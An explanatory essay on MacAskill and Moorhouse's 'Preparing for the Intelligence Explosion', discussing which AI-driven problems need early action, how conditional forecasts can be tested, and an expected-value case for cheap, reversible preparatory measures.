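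In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They ask what problems such a decade would bring, rather than narrating how it would unfold. Their list includes new weapons of mass destruction, small groups using AI to seize power, the rights of digital minds, and competing claims to resources in space.

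They then argue that some problems can wait, because people may be able to hand problems that arise late to AI systems that are much better at solving them. Work on a problem has to start early if the chance to act will pass before such help arrives. One example is setting rules about who controls the most powerful AI, because whoever already controls it could block them.

Conditional claims of the form "if A happens, B will be a problem" require neither a date for A nor a model of a superior mind. Many depend only on a difference in speed. The Manhattan Project took almost three years from its start to the first nuclear test. At ten times the pace, it would have taken three and a half months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a major law. One can be fairly confident that slow institutions would struggle at that pace, even without knowing what anyone would invent.

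The obvious objection is that nobody can score these claims in time. They remain untested unless A happens, and it happens only once, when it is too late to find out whose advice was good. Tetlock and colleagues stress that experts need feedback to turn knowledge into accurate forecasts. Experts get no feedback here, so even a long, persuasive list of plausible dangers could be wrong.

Some of the links can be tested beforehand. Researchers can measure now how long governments take to respond to a new AI ability, or whether AI advice improves decisions, and both bear on what would happen at ten times the speed. Preparation also doesn't require precise probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance of the fast decade, in which a measure would reduce a loss of 1,000 units by 1%. The expected benefit is 3 units. If the chance is only 10%, the expected benefit is still 1 unit, so a measure that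 costs half a unit is worth taking either way.

This works only if we know the measure helps. If it is as likely to increase the loss by 1% as to reduce it by 1%, the expected benefit is zero, however large the stakes. An early treaty on space resources might prevent a land grab, or it might lock in rules that a better-informed generation would regret. The case for acting now is therefore much stronger for cheap, reversible steps, such as training officials or building tools to check AI systems, than for permanent rules about conditions nobody has yet seen.
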